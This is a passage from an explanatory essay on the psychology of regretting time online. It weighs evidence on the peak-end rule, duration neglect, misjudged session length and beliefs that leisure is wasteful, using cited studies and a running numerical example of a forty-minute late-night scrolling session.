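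| Long session, 40 minutes | 3, 3, 2, 2, 4, 1, 1, −2 | 70 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Long session plus five mild minutes | 3, 3, 2, 2, 4, 1, 1, −2, 1 | 75 | 1.67 | 2.5 |

According to the rule, the person should remember the fifteen-minute session much more fondly than the forty-minute one, although it contained less pleasure. Going by that memory, the person would misjudge which session gave more pleasure but would still choose the better evening. Stopping after fifteen minutes leaves twenty-five minutes for sleep, which was worth 2 a minute in the example, so the whole forty minutes would be worth 100 instead of 70.

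The last row adds five minutes rated 1 to the end of the session. This would raise the peak-end score from 1 to 2.5, even though the extra minutes add only 5 rating-minutes of pleasure and displace sleep worth 10. The person could therefore remember the session as better when staying online had made the night worse overall, and a designer could improve ratings by adding a pleasant ending. The row also distinguishes the peak-end rule from a plain average, which would fall slightly with the added minutes.

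With equal weights on the peak and the ending, the peak-end rule gives the forty-minute session a score of 1, which is lower than the true average of 1.75 but still above neutral. If the peak has weight w and the ending has weight 1 − w, the score is 4w − 2(1 − w), or 6w − 2. This is negative only if w is below one third, which means the ending counts more than twice as much as the peak. The equal-weight rule can therefore account for a lukewarm memory of this session, but a flat "I did not enjoy it" would need some further explanation.

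### Why a strong correlation does not settle the question

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results on how people judge past experiences. The peak-end measure correlated 0.581 with the later judgments (95% interval 0.487 to 0.661), so it accounts for about a third of the variation in them. It predicted them better than the first moment, the least intense moment or the general trend did. The length of the experience had essentially no effect, although that finding has limits.

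The peak-end measure predicted judgments about as well as the plain average of all the moments, which is what someone with an unbiased memory would report if asked how an experience felt overall. Good sessions tend to have better high points and better endings than bad ones, so a person who remembered the average perfectly would give judgments that also correlated with the peak and the end, even if they paid no special attention to either. The correlation of 0.581 shows that the peak-end rule is a good shortcut for predicting judgments, but it doesn't show that memory distorts them.

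The film-clip study already had this difficulty. Fredrickson and Kahneman also calculated the average feeling during each clip, but left it out of their main analysis because it added no information beyond the peak and the end.

Researchers can get around the problem by accounting for the average statistically. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2024) did this in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, a study of 1,889 people in Germany and Poland. Participants reported how happy they were four or five times a day for four weeks, giving 131,575 reports. Afterwards, everyone rated the statement "In general, I feel happy." Some also rated how happy they had felt over the past four weeks, while others estimated their average answer to the daily question.

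Scharbert and colleagues then used the average of a person's reports, their happiest report and their last report together to predict each later judgment. The table gives the weight of each predictor. A weight of 0.13 means that when that predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same, the predicted judgment rises by 0.13 standard deviations.

| What people judged afterwards | Number of people | Weight of the average | Weight of the peak | Weight of the end |
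|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness in general | 1,889 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Happiness over the past four weeks | 411 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Their average answer in the daily reports | 374 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The average report mattered most for all three questions. The peak (the single best report) and the end (the last report) both had a clear but small influence on answers to the general question. Adding them raised the share of variation explained from 45.7% to 48.1%. For the question about the past four weeks, only the end made a detectable difference, and that result was borderline. Neither had a detectable effect when people estimated their average answer.

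Most of the apparent influence of the peak comes from the average. The happiest report had a raw correlation of 0.48 with general happiness, but it also correlated 0.57 with the average, which correlated 0.68 with general happiness. If people had relied on the average alone, the peak would still have correlated with their judgments at about 0.57 × 0.68, or 0.39.

When the researchers defined the peak as a person's best week instead of their best single report, the peak influenced even the estimates of the average answer (a weight of 0.21). People may remember a wonderful week better than a wonderful moment. But a week is a quarter of the whole period, so it overlaps heavily with the average, and Scharbert and colleagues warn that this could inflate the effect.

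In research on time online, asking "How do you feel about this app?" probably invites more influence from striking or recent moments than asking how someone felt, on average, during last night's session. Still, this evidence comes from a month of moods, which is very different from forty minutes of videos, and about four in five participants were women. The pattern also differed for anxiety, stress and energy, so it may not carry over to regret. Participants remembered being happier than they had reported, but also more anxious and more stressed, so their memories exaggerated both good and bad feelings.

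Scharbert and colleagues also question whether the influence of peaks and endings is always a bias. People can judge from recent feelings how their life is developing, which is relevant to how happy they are in general. A similar argument applies to a feed, because the last five minutes of a session are probably the best guide to how the next five would have felt. The −2 is therefore useful for deciding when to stop tomorrow, even though it would be a poor summary of the evening.

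Alaybek and colleagues also cite a study that directly challenges the idea that people overweight endings. Tully and Meyvis (2016) reproduced results that seem to show this effect, but found evidence that other processes were responsible. They conclude that a moment does not gain extra influence merely by coming last. In the cold-water experiment, the effect of coming last is hard to separate from other effects, because the final half-minute of the long trial was also milder than what came before and made the trial one that improved. Any of these features could have led students to choose the long trial.

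### Rearranging tasks on a screen

Another way around the problem is to change only the order of an experience's parts. The total and the average then stay the same, so any difference in people's preferences must come from the order. Cockburn, Quinn and Gutwin (2017) did this in *The Effects of Interaction Sequencing on User Experience and Preference* with a simple computer task, dragging a black square onto an outline. In some tasks the software helped by snapping the square into place. In others it snapped the square to the wrong spot, and the user had to drop it and pick it up again while holding down a key. After two series of tasks, people chose which series they would rather repeat.

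In the first experiment, with 46 computer science students, 63% preferred to have the helpful tasks at the end rather than the start, and the same share preferred to have the annoying tasks at the start rather than the end. Both results fit the idea that endings matter, but with so few people they could have been due to chance.

Cockburn and colleagues then made the annoying tasks more annoying, simplified the rest of each series and recruited 73 students. Each series now had twelve ordinary tasks and either four helpful or four annoying ones. For the helpful tasks, 68% of people preferred having them at the end rather than the start, and 81% at the end rather than the middle. For the annoying tasks, 74% preferred the start to the end, and 60% preferred the middle to the end, though the 60% result could be due to chance. The researchers found no sign that people gave special weight to how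 a series began.

These results are better evidence for the influence of endings than any correlation between ratings, but the influence may fade quickly. When the series with the helpful ending came second, just before the question, 94% of people chose it over the series with the helpful start, compared with only 42% when it came first. A series with helpful tasks took about 24 seconds, so a strong preference disappeared after less than half a minute of other dragging. People may have been responding to their most recent experience rather than to how a series ended, which would fit Tully and Meyvis's doubts. *First impressions or good endings?*, by Sinclair, Wang and Adcock (2024), reports a similar pattern across nine studies with 569 people, in which preferences depended on when rewards came and when the researchers asked.

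Other experiments with screens have produced weaker results. In an earlier study that Cockburn and colleagues summarise, people set 25 on-screen sliders, spread over five pages, to exact values. The researchers varied the number of sliders on each page to change when the lightest or heaviest pages came. People's choices followed the peak-end rule when the researchers changed the peak and the end together, but not clearly when they changed only one of them.

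Games are closer to what people do in their free time. In *Peak-End Effects on Player Experience in Casual Games* (2016), Gutwin and colleagues rearranged the difficulty of a pattern-matching game and a reaction game, then varied how well a shooting game matched each player's skill. The order strongly affected how challenging people remembered the games to be. For fun, enjoyment and the wish to play again, some results supported the peak-end rule and others showed no clear difference, but none went significantly against it.

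Cockburn and colleagues report that only one of the eight tests of players' preferences in that study matched the rule's prediction. If order had no effect, eight independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, would still produce at least one apparent success about a third of the time. The games therefore provide little evidence that a good ending makes people want to play again, though the tests could have missed small effects. Difficulty is also only a rough stand-in for displeasure, since many players enjoy a hard final round.

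Browsing a website comes closer to ordinary use. In the master's thesis *Are memories consistent with experience?* (Noponen, 2019), people rated a website while using it, immediately afterwards and a week later. The later ratings mostly agreed with those made during the visit. The peak and the end also correlated strongly with the later ratings, but less strongly after a week. As before, these correlations could arise even if people remembered the average accurately, and the general agreement between the ratings suggests they did.

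### When does a session on an endless feed end?

The end of a session on a feed is less clear than the end of a film clip or a cold-water trial, because a feed has no last item. The end could be the last video the person watches, the moment they look at the clock, or the moment they put down the phone and lie awake. The experiments described above do not show which moment counts, and most of what follows is conjecture.

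A study of conversation suggests that an ending's effect on memory depends on whether people believe it is final. As Fredrickson and Kahneman describe it, Fredrickson (1991) had pairs of strangers talk for three half-hour sessions and later rate how they had felt at several points. Among people who thought the relationship would end that day, overall ratings closely matched their feelings during the last conversation. Among those who expected to meet again, the match disappeared. If feeds work the same way, someone who expects to open the app again at breakfast may not treat the last video of the night as an ending. That video would then have no special influence on how they remember the session, and the peak-end rule would predict their memory poorly.

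People can also enjoy an experience more when they know it is about to end, according to the University of Michigan's *Experiences are better when we know they're about to end*. Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth gave 52 students a series of chocolates without telling them in advance how many there would be. Users of an endless feed are never told that a video is the last one, so they may miss this added enjoyment. This is only a guess based on a study of chocolates, and a notice that the feed had ended might annoy someone who wanted to continue.

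The way people stop may matter more. Suppose someone scrolls until a five-minute stretch feels worse than neutral, then puts the phone down. Every such session ends on a negative feeling, however enjoyable the rest was. If endings carry extra weight, the person will remember all these sessions as worse than they were, because boredom was the signal to stop. Sessions that end for an outside reason, such as a bus arriving, would not have this bias. Researchers could test the idea by comparing people's memories of the two kinds of session after accounting for how they felt on average.

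Noticing the clock might be an even worse ending. If the scroller sees that it is past midnight and feels −5 for half a minute, the session's total of 70 rating-minutes falls by only 2.5. But if the peak is the most intense feeling of either kind, this moment is both the peak and the end, and the score drops from 1 to −5. If the peak is the best moment, the score drops to −0.5. Both scores are negative, so the rule predicts an unpleasant memory of a session that was pleasant for 35 of its 40 minutes. Scharbert and colleagues compared similar definitions and found that the best moment usually predicted remembered happiness better than the most extreme one.

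Pham and Duff's study of imagined afternoons gives some reason to doubt that noticing the time does so much damage by itself. Both versions of their story ended with the reader noticing the time, but people in the main study expected little let-down unless the session had taken the place of something planned. People seem to expect noticing the time to hurt mainly when it reminds them of something they have missed.

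If a session ends at midnight with someone thinking "I should be asleep," that thought is already a judgment about the evening. If they say the same the next morning, they may simply hold the same opinion at both times. Researchers would record a bad final moment followed by a bad verdict, as the peak-end rule predicts, even if memory had distorted nothing. To separate the two explanations, they would need to ask people at the end of a session how the last video felt and, separately, how they felt about still being awake.

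## Does the length of a session count in the verdict?

The film-clip experiment and the meta-analysis both found *duration neglect*: an episode's length had little effect on how people remembered it. But "I wasted two hours" is a complaint about length, and few people would say the same about two minutes.

The finding is compatible with the complaint because it concerns how a session felt, while the complaint concerns what the session displaced. A remembered feeling works like an average, so an evening that felt like a 2 throughout is still a 2 whether it lasted twenty minutes or forty. The loss is a total, so it grows with every minute. In the running example, where sleep was worth 2 a minute, twenty minutes online displaced 40 rating-minutes of sleep and forty minutes displaced 80. A person can therefore ignore length when saying how a session felt and still rely on it when saying that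 the session was a waste.

### When people take length into account

Ariely and Loewenstein (2000), in *When does duration matter in judgment and decision making?*, suspected that some duration neglect came from how researchers worded their questions. Someone who asks "How painful was it?" usually wants to know how bad it got, so describing the worst moment is a good answer. People may also rate an experience against others of the same kind, which can hide differences in length. In four parallel studies, participants paid more attention to duration when the response format depended less on these habits. In one study, participants stated what payment they would want for accepting pain, and the length of the pain mattered a good deal.

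"Was that a waste of time?" is closer to the question about payment than to the question about pain, because it would be odd to judge whether time was wasted without considering how much was spent.

Daniel Kahneman disagreed with parts of this work, and the three researchers set out their differences in *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein, 2000). They agree that people normally form an impression of an episode that leaves out its length, and often rely on that impression, but that people use length when something draws attention to it. Length may be the main thing people remember about commuting or labour pain. Kahneman himself thinks people store an episode's length separately from how it felt. If so, someone who says "it was fun, but it was two hours" is drawing on two different memories.

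Kahneman disagreed with Ariely and Loewenstein about whether people also neglect duration when they make choices. Kahneman pointed to 89 colonoscopy patients who said, about a month after the procedure, whether they would choose another colonoscopy or a stomach X-ray. Their preferences had almost no correlation (0.01) with how long the procedure had lasted. Ariely and Loewenstein replied that drugs can disturb the sense of time, and that only 17% of the patients in the study had gone without them.

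Ariely and Loewenstein also argued that neglecting length leads to bad choices only in unusual circumstances, when people don't know how long the next experience will last and can't choose its length, but past durations are a good guide to future ones. An endless feed may come closer to meeting these conditions than most experiences do. Users can stop whenever they like, but many lose track of time or find it hard to stop, and someone who scrolls for forty minutes most nights will probably do so again.

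Familiarity can also make people more sensitive to length. Morewedge, Kassam and colleagues propose in *Duration sensitivity depends on stimulus familiarity* (2009) that people ignore length when they judge an experience in isolation because they have nothing to compare it with. A familiar experience gives them a comparison, so a commuter knows that fifty minutes is a slow trip home. But commuters learn how long the trip takes because they have to arrive somewhere by a certain time. Someone who scrolls every night may never find out how long a session usually lasts, and so may not recognize forty minutes as a long one.

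### Making length visible

People can neglect length even when they don't have to rely on memory. Varey and Kahneman's participants had the discomfort ratings in front of them, yet the length of a list hardly affected their answers. Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, suspected that the list format caused this neglect, because averaging a column of numbers feels more natural than adding it up.

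In one study, 113 students judged 36 imaginary episodes. Some saw each episode's ratings as a list of numbers, and others saw the same ratings as a bar chart with room for ten five-minute bars, so a short episode left most of the chart empty. Students who saw lists rated episodes of 15, 25 and 35 minutes as about equally bad, while those who saw charts rated longer episodes as worse.

Liersch and McKenzie also worked out which method best matched each student's answers. Among students who saw the ordinary lists, 59% seemed to average all the ratings, 19% to average the peak and the end, and 5% to add up the ratings. This supports the earlier suspicion that Varey and Kahneman's result did not depend on peaks and endings. Among those who saw the charts, adding was the most common method (37%), but 34% seemed to rely on the peak and the end.

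A second experiment, with 120 students, showed why the charts worked. When the researchers ended each chart where the episode ended, students partly neglected length again. With full charts, students had apparently been judging how much of the chart was filled. The ratings 2, 5, 8 fill 15% of a full chart, and the longer series 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 fills 35%. If each chart ends with its episode, both series fill half.

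The same could apply to a chart of someone's evening online. A long session would look long on a chart scaled to the whole evening, but not on one stretched to fit the session. However, the students were judging imaginary discomfort, and their charts showed feeling as well as time. A screen-time report that gives only minutes draws attention to length and leaves out whether the person enjoyed the session.

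### Regret, length and intention

After each session they logged, Ahmed and colleagues asked people to rate the time they had spent against the time they had intended, from "much less" (1) to "much more" (7). This rating measures the *intention-usage gap*, the difference a user perceives between the time they meant to spend and the time they spent. Across the 1,445 sessions, regret correlated more strongly with this gap (0.48) than with logged length (0.20).

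The researchers then predicted regret from length alone, from the gap alone and from both together, allowing for differences in how much regret people generally report. The table gives the coefficients with their 95% intervals.

| Predictors in the model | Logged length | Perceived gap |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.36 (0.27 to 0.44) | |
| Gap only | | 0.76 (0.69 to 0.83) |
| Both | 0.18 (0.09 to 0.26) | 0.72 (0.65 to 0.80) |

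Judging by their size, the coefficients seem to show how many points regret rises on its seven-point scale when a predictor rises by one standard deviation. One standard deviation is about 13 minutes for length and 1.4 points for the gap. Once the gap was in the model, adding length barely improved the predictions. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that people mind losing control of their time more than they mind the time itself.

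The comparison is biased towards the gap, though, because people reported the gap and their regret in the same survey. Someone who is annoyed about a session may answer both questions harshly, and "I spent much more time than I meant to" is itself a way of expressing regret, but annoyance cannot change the length the phone logged. Many people also open an app with no particular length of time in mind, so they can only decide what they had intended once they know how the session went. Researchers could avoid both problems by asking people for a planned length before they start and subtracting it from the logged length, although the question might make people stop sooner.

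Putting both predictors in one model also causes a problem, because length partly determines the gap. A person who planned ten minutes and stayed for forty has overrun because the session was long, so holding the gap constant removes part of the effect of length. Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020) make this objection in *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, arguing in a dispute about teenagers' mental health that researchers should not control for a step in the causal chain they are studying.

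In the table, adding the perceived gap reduced the coefficient for length from 0.36 to 0.18. Since the gap's own coefficient is 0.72, this drop implies that the gap rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of length (0.72 × 0.25 = 0.18). If long sessions cause regret partly by exceeding people's intentions, this accounts for roughly half of the association between length and regret. The fairer estimate of length's total influence would then be 0.36, which is still modest.

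The 0.25 also means that people's sense of having overrun was only weakly related to how long they had been online. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because twenty minutes is an overrun for someone who meant to check one message but not for someone who sat down to watch a twenty-minute video.

### Short sessions and long days

Most of the sessions were too short to be called a wasted evening. The median session lasted 1.4 minutes, a quarter lasted less than about 19 seconds, and the longest lasted 149 minutes. The app ended a session whenever the person switched to another app, so a long scroll interrupted to answer a message would count as two sessions.

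Two lost hours may therefore consist of eighty visits of a minute and a half. Someone who regrets the total is judging length, but the length of any single visit would do little to predict that regret. One result hints that daily totals matter. Ahmed and colleagues also tried to predict, before a session began, whether a person would regret it more than they usually did. The two most useful pieces of phone data were the person's screen time on the previous day and their screen time so far that day. The researchers do not report whether more screen time meant more regret. Given one regretted session and one other session, the model picked out the regretted one about 73% of the time when it had already learned from that person's data. For a new person, it did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

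If regret depends more on what a session displaces than on its length, the same number of minutes should cause more regret when they displace something valuable. The higher regret after late-night sessions fits this idea. Regret was also 0.18 points higher when people had just been using a productivity app, such as email or notes, but the 95% interval ran from −0.09 to 0.42, so this difference could be due to chance.

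The participants were 18 to 33 years old and averaged about 22, and all used social media heavily enough to qualify for the study. One participant supplied about 17% of the sessions. The results may not hold for older people, or for people who go online less often but stay longer.

An earlier and larger project also found that length mattered little. Lukoff, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Smartphone Use Meaningful or Meaningless?*, combined interviews and experience sampling with logs of 86,402 sessions of app use. According to Ahmed and colleagues, session length in that project predicted neither how meaningful nor how problematic a session felt. People found their phone use less meaningful when they were passing the time out of habit, seeking entertainment or browsing social media passively. However, meaningfulness and regret were only weakly correlated (−0.18) in Ahmed and colleagues'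 own data, so people often found a session fairly meaningless without much regretting it.

These results help to explain why people dislike time limits. In *MyTime*, a paper on a tool for cutting down on phone use, Hiniker, Hong and colleagues report that people commonly struggle to keep the limits they set for themselves. Participants interviewed by Ahmed and colleagues said they dismissed such limits or learned to ignore them. One complained that blockers don't account for whether screen time is meaningful. Another said they would have got bored and stopped, but continued because the blocker appeared.

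### Misjudging the minutes

A person who complains about wasting two hours online needs some idea of how long they were there. Psychologists distinguish between judging time while paying attention to it and judging it afterwards without having expected the question. The first depends mainly on attention and the second mainly on memory. Absorption uses up attention, as Pham and Duff argued, so an absorbing session should feel shorter than it is while it lasts.

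Ahmed and colleagues interviewed 16 of their participants and grouped two kinds of experience as "time blindness". Some people didn't notice the time passing. One picked up her phone to relax before sleep and found that "suddenly two hours has passed by". Others, including one with a deadline, knew they were staying too long and carried on anyway. The term fits only the first group. People in the second group hadn't misjudged anything, so they would learn little from a log.

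*Encoding, storage and judgment of experienced frequency and duration* reports an experiment in which people judged fairly accurately how often they had seen something, but their judgments of how long they had seen it were almost unrelated to the real time and depended on how often it had appeared. They judged duration better when they had paid sustained attention or when the material was richer. If the same is true of feeds, a person who watches sixty clips may remember a longer session than someone who spends the same time watching one film. That would work against the tendency of absorption to make a session seem shorter.

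The German students studied by Naab and colleagues remembered longer sessions in a general survey than they reported from day to day, possibly because long sessions are easier to recall than the dozens of brief ones between them. So it isn't safe to assume that people always underestimate their time online.

Twenge and colleagues were addressing a dispute that was partly about how far such estimates can be trusted. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski had compared teenagers' general estimates of their screen time with time diaries, in which people record what they did on a particular day. The correlation was only 0.18, and they concluded that the estimates were not useful. Twenge and colleagues replied that the two measures often covered different activities. When they compared estimates and diaries for the same activity, weekday gaming, in Irish data, the correlation was 0.33. They added that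 the estimates referred to a typical weekday and the diary to a single one, which would lower the correlation even if everyone answered accurately.

A correlation of 0.33 leaves about 89% of the variation in the diaries unexplained. It doesn't show whether people guess too high or too low. If everyone remembered exactly half of their true time, the correlation would be perfect even though every answer was wrong. Diaries also rely on people's own reports, so they are a weaker check than a phone's log.

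### Learning that twenty minutes were forty

Suppose the scroller in the running example remembers being online for twenty minutes, but the phone's log shows forty. The log records only time, so it gives them no reason to change their mind about how the session felt. They would, however, now compare the session with forty minutes of sleep instead of twenty.

Let T be the length of the session in minutes, a the average feeling per minute as the person remembers it, and s the value per minute of the alternative, which is 2 here. The session was better than the alternative by T × (a − s), or worse if the result is negative.

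| Remembered feeling per minute | Compared with sleep, if 20 minutes | Compared with sleep, if 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 better | 40 better |
| 2 | equal | equal |
| 1.75 (the true average) | 5 worse | 10 worse |
| 1 | 20 worse | 40 worse |

Doubling the length of a session doubles the difference in value between the session and sleep, but doesn't reverse it. Someone who remembers the session as better than sleep should therefore be more pleased with it after seeing from the log that it was longer than they thought. Most people would probably expect to be dismayed instead, and they might be, for good reasons.

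Some minutes of the session may have displaced more than others. Suppose the scroller had twenty minutes to spare before bedtime, so only the second twenty displaced sleep. The first twenty minutes were worth 50 and displaced nothing of value. The second twenty were worth 20 and displaced sleep worth 40. Someone who thinks the session lasted twenty minutes sees nothing to regret, but the log shows that it lasted forty, so they would have been better off by 20 if they had stopped after the first twenty.

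The person may also have planned to spend only twenty minutes, believed that they kept to the plan, and then learned from the log that they spent twice as long. In Ahmed and colleagues' model with both predictors, moving from the midpoint of the gap scale to 6 is associated with about one extra point of regret out of seven. But that result describes differences between sessions, and the researchers did not test what happens when someone learns that they misjudged the time.

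Dismay could also come from misjudging the minutes a person has forgotten. Suppose they remember twenty minutes of the session and value them at 2 a minute, or 40 in total. The log adds twenty minutes they can't recall, and they assume nothing worthwhile happened in them. They now value the whole session at 40, compared with 80 for sleep, so it seems 40 worse. It was really worth 70, only 10 less than sleep. Before seeing the log, they thought the two were equal, which was closer to the truth. Correcting the length made their verdict less accurate because they undervalued the forgotten minutes.

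Looking through screenshots of the session, as Guo and colleagues' participants did, might keep people from counting forgotten minutes as empty. The screenshots could show, for example, that twenty forgotten minutes included the funniest video of the night. They would also show the dull stretch at the end, which the person may have forgotten too.

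## How far do beliefs about screens and leisure shape the verdict?

People rarely have screenshots to remind them of an evening online, so they usually judge it after forgetting much of it. They may fill the gaps with their general beliefs about scrolling. The person who valued twenty remembered minutes at 2 a minute and twenty forgotten ones at 0 put the session at 40, when it was really worth 70. If they believed that scrolling is generally unpleasant, say −1 a minute, they would value the forgotten minutes at −20 and the session at 20.

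### Answering from memory or from belief

Robinson and Clore (2002), in *Belief and Feeling*, proposed an *accessibility model*, in which people report their emotions using the most specific information they can reach. *Feeling and Thinking about It Are Two Different Things*, a paper on measuring emotion in extreme sports, lists four kinds of information. The most specific is the current feeling, which a person can report while it lasts but cannot store. Once it has passed, people can reconstruct how they felt from memories of particular moments. When those are missing, they use beliefs about the type of situation, such as the belief that holidays are happy, and as a last resort, beliefs about what they themselves are like.

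A general question can have the same effect as forgetting. "How do you feel about your screen time?" does not refer to any particular evening, and people are unlikely to review six months of evenings to answer it.

Response times support this account. Robinson and Barrett (2009), in *Belief and Feeling in Self-reports of Emotion*, describe earlier experiments in which people said how they had felt over periods of different lengths. Up to a few weeks, people took longer to judge longer periods, as expected if they were retrieving and combining memories. Beyond that, answers became slightly faster. People judged the last few years about as quickly as the last few months, which suggests they had stopped searching their memories.

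Robinson and Barrett then tested whether quick answers follow beliefs more closely. In their first study, 69 students rated how much they generally felt each of 60 emotions. Students with high self-esteem reported more pleasant emotions and fewer unpleasant ones, and this link was stronger in fast answers than in slow ones. Two more small studies found the same pattern when students rated their emotions over long periods, but not when they rated how they felt right now. These studies concern beliefs about oneself, so applying them to beliefs about scrolling is an extrapolation.

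The model can predict how answers to general questions about screen time differ from answers to questions about one session. If a share b of answers comes from belief and the rest from memory, the average answer is A = (1 − b)M + bB, where M is the feeling supplied by memory and B is the feeling supplied by belief. General questions raise b. In the table, memory is perfectly accurate, so M is the running example's true average of 1.75.

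| What the person believes scrolling is like | Answer about last night (b = 0.2) | Answer about scrolling in general (b = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant (−1) | 1.2 | −0.45 |
| Great fun (3) | 2.0 | 2.75 |

A general question therefore gets a harsher answer only from people whose belief is harsher than their experience, and a kinder one from everyone else. This would explain why the German students studied by Naab and colleagues rated YouTube as more entertaining in a general survey than in reports from daily life. *What Students Think They Feel Differs from What They Really Feel*, which applies the model to emotions at school, notes that general ratings were also sometimes higher and sometimes lower than momentary ones in earlier studies.

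A person can easily believe both that YouTube is entertaining and that watching it wastes time. Their answers to a general survey would then exaggerate both the fun and the waste, so the prediction of harsher answers applies mainly to questions about waste, guilt or regret.

### Television in general and television last night

Television offers a rough test of how far these beliefs matter. The time-use researcher John Robinson compared two American surveys that both rated activities from 0 (dislike a great deal) to 10 (enjoy a great deal). *Measuring Social Well Being (SWB) in Real Time* (Robinson and Tracy, 2015) gives the figures. In 1975, about 2,000 people rated how much they enjoyed 22 activities in general. In 1985, another 2,538 people rated each activity they had done the previous day.

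| Activity | In general, 1975 | Yesterday, 1985 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 5.9 | 7.8 | +1.9 |
| Playing sports | 6.5 | 9.2 | +2.7 |
| Films, plays and arts | 6.5 | 8.5 | +2.0 |
| Reading books | 7.0 | 8.3 | +1.3 |
| Going to church | 7.3 | 8.5 | +1.2 |
| Outings | 8.2 | 7.1 | −1.1 |
| Paid work | 8.0 | 7.0 | −1.0 |
| Caring for children | 8.9 | 6.9 | −2.0 |

People rated television nearly two points higher when they were rating what they had watched than when they were rating television in general. Robinson and Tracy suggest that people may consider most television a waste of time and still feel that "the programs I saw last night were pretty good". The higher rating also relies on memory, but of specific programmes watched the day before.

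But ratings of most other leisure activities also rose. Robinson and Tracy raise the possibility that general ratings of sports, church and films may be lower because they include people who never do these things, and who would therefore have no such activity to rate from the previous day. Ratings of the eight other free-time activities with similar names in both surveys rose by about 1 point on average, which leaves roughly 0.9 points of television's rise to explain. Non-participants are less likely to account for television's rise because so many people watch it, but the surveys also used different people, ten years apart, and the programmes had changed.

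By contrast, people rated work and child care higher in general than on a particular day, which makes sense if general answers reflect how much people think they ought to value an activity. In Salon's *What time bind?* (1997), a researcher on the American time-diary project said that people usually overestimated their working week by one to seven hours, and similarly attributed this to the status of being busy. Respectability cannot explain all the ratings, though, since reading and churchgoing are also respectable and people rated them higher on a particular day than in general.

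In a later survey, conducted from 2010 to 2013, about 36,000 Americans rated three randomly chosen activities from the previous day for happiness, sadness, stress, pain and tiredness. Robinson and Tracy combined these ratings into one score. Television scored 2.6, compared with an average of 3.4 for free-time activities and 2.5 for laundry. These ratings of particular occasions were about as unfavorable to television as people's general opinion of it had been in 1975. However, tiredness lowers an activity's score, and people may watch television because they are tired. Together, the surveys give the prediction some support but do not show that the low opinion of television was mistaken.

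### A complaint older than the phone

The belief that screens waste time was familiar long before social media. *The People Look at Television* (Steiner, 1963) reported a national survey by Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research that asked Americans how they felt about the amount of time they spent watching television. By 1991 researchers were discussing "TV addiction" as a disorder, according to *Beyond time spent online* (Lehenbauer-Baum, Klaps and colleagues, 2026). In 2013 the American psychiatric manual listed internet gaming disorder among conditions needing further study. Nautilus' *You May Not Need to Slow Your Scroll* reports that in early 2023 the US Surgeon General warned that excessive social media use can affect the brain in ways similar to substance abuse.

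This history could mean that people worry about every new screen regardless of how it affects them, or that each screen really did take time from things they cared about more.

The belief may also be about leisure in general, with screens as one example. Tonietto, Malkoc and colleagues (2021), in *Viewing leisure as wasteful undermines enjoyment*, suggest several sources for it. Leisure sometimes does take time from work or chores, and people may assume it does even when it doesn't. Many people feel they have too much to do, so they keep other uses of their time in mind. And being overworked has become a mark of status, which implies that free time produces nothing of value.

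### When the belief changes the experience

Tonietto and colleagues tested whether people who think leisure is wasteful enjoy it less, using four studies with 1,310 people in total. To measure the belief, they asked how strongly people agreed with five statements, such as "Time spent on leisure activities is often wasted time."

In the first study, 302 people recalled what they had done for Halloween a few days earlier and rated their enjoyment from 0 to 100. Some had done something mainly for its own sake, such as going to a party, while others had done something that also served a purpose, such as taking their children trick-or-treating. In the first group, people whose belief was one standard deviation stronger reported about 3.6 points less enjoyment, but in the second group the belief made no detectable difference.

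The second study asked 199 students how much they usually enjoyed various activities. Students who held the belief more strongly again reported less enjoyment of leisure pursued for its own sake, including watching television and relaxing, but the correlation was only −0.16. The belief correlated more strongly with depression (0.33) and anxiety (0.39). These results cannot show which came first, since depressed people may get little from their free time and conclude that it is a waste. The accessibility model raises another problem, because people may base their ratings of how much they *usually* enjoy leisure partly on the belief the researchers were measuring.

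In their last two studies, Tonietto and colleagues therefore changed what people believed. Students read an article made to look like it came from the *New York Times*, supposedly to judge how well it was written. They then watched a funny cat video as a break and rated how much they enjoyed it and how fun it was.

| What the article argued | Third study (458 students) | Fourth study (351 students) |
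|---|---|---|
| Leisure is wasteful | 55.1 | |
| Leisure is unproductive | 53.9 | |
| Leisure is productive | 63.0 | |
| Leisure is wasteful, and this makes it good for you | | 59.2 |
| (An article about coffee makers) | 63.8 | 67.1 |

In the third study, the two critical articles together lowered enjoyment by about 9 points out of 100. The difference between the "wasteful" article and the article about coffee makers alone fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). The article praising leisure as productive did not raise enjoyment.

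Students who had just read that leisure is bad might have given the video low marks because they guessed that the researchers expected it. To address this, the fourth study used an article that praised leisure for being wasteful, and enjoyment still fell by about 8 points (p = 0.016). Some students could still have taken a hint from the word "wasteful", but the article's favourable tone makes that less likely. The belief that leisure is wasteful also reduced enjoyment in an additional experiment in which 189 students played the video game Tetris.

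Students rated the cat video just after it ended, so the experiments measured remembered utility after a very short delay. Reading the article may have made students enjoy the video less, or it may have made them rate it lower even though they enjoyed it just as much. Tonietto and colleagues favour the first explanation. They suggest that people who consider leisure unproductive keep thinking of better uses of their time and so become less absorbed.

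If they are right, the belief also lowers moment utility. An effect of 8 points out of 100 corresponds to 0.8 points on the running example's scale from −5 to 5. If the effect were equally large for scrolling and lasted for forty minutes, the session would be worth 38 rating-minutes instead of 70. Believing that scrolling is a waste of time would then have increased the session's shortfall relative to sleep from 10 rating-minutes to 42.

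A belief can also affect a momentary rating without changing the feeling. Stone, Schneider and Smyth (2022), in *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, question whether people who receive a prompt report how they feel at that moment. They describe a small study in which interviewers phoned people at random times and asked which period they had been thinking of when they rated their feelings. Of those with minimal training, 68% said they had focused on the moment before the call, compared with 98% of those trained more thoroughly. The rest of the minimally trained group may have drawn on the rest of the day or on how they usually feel.

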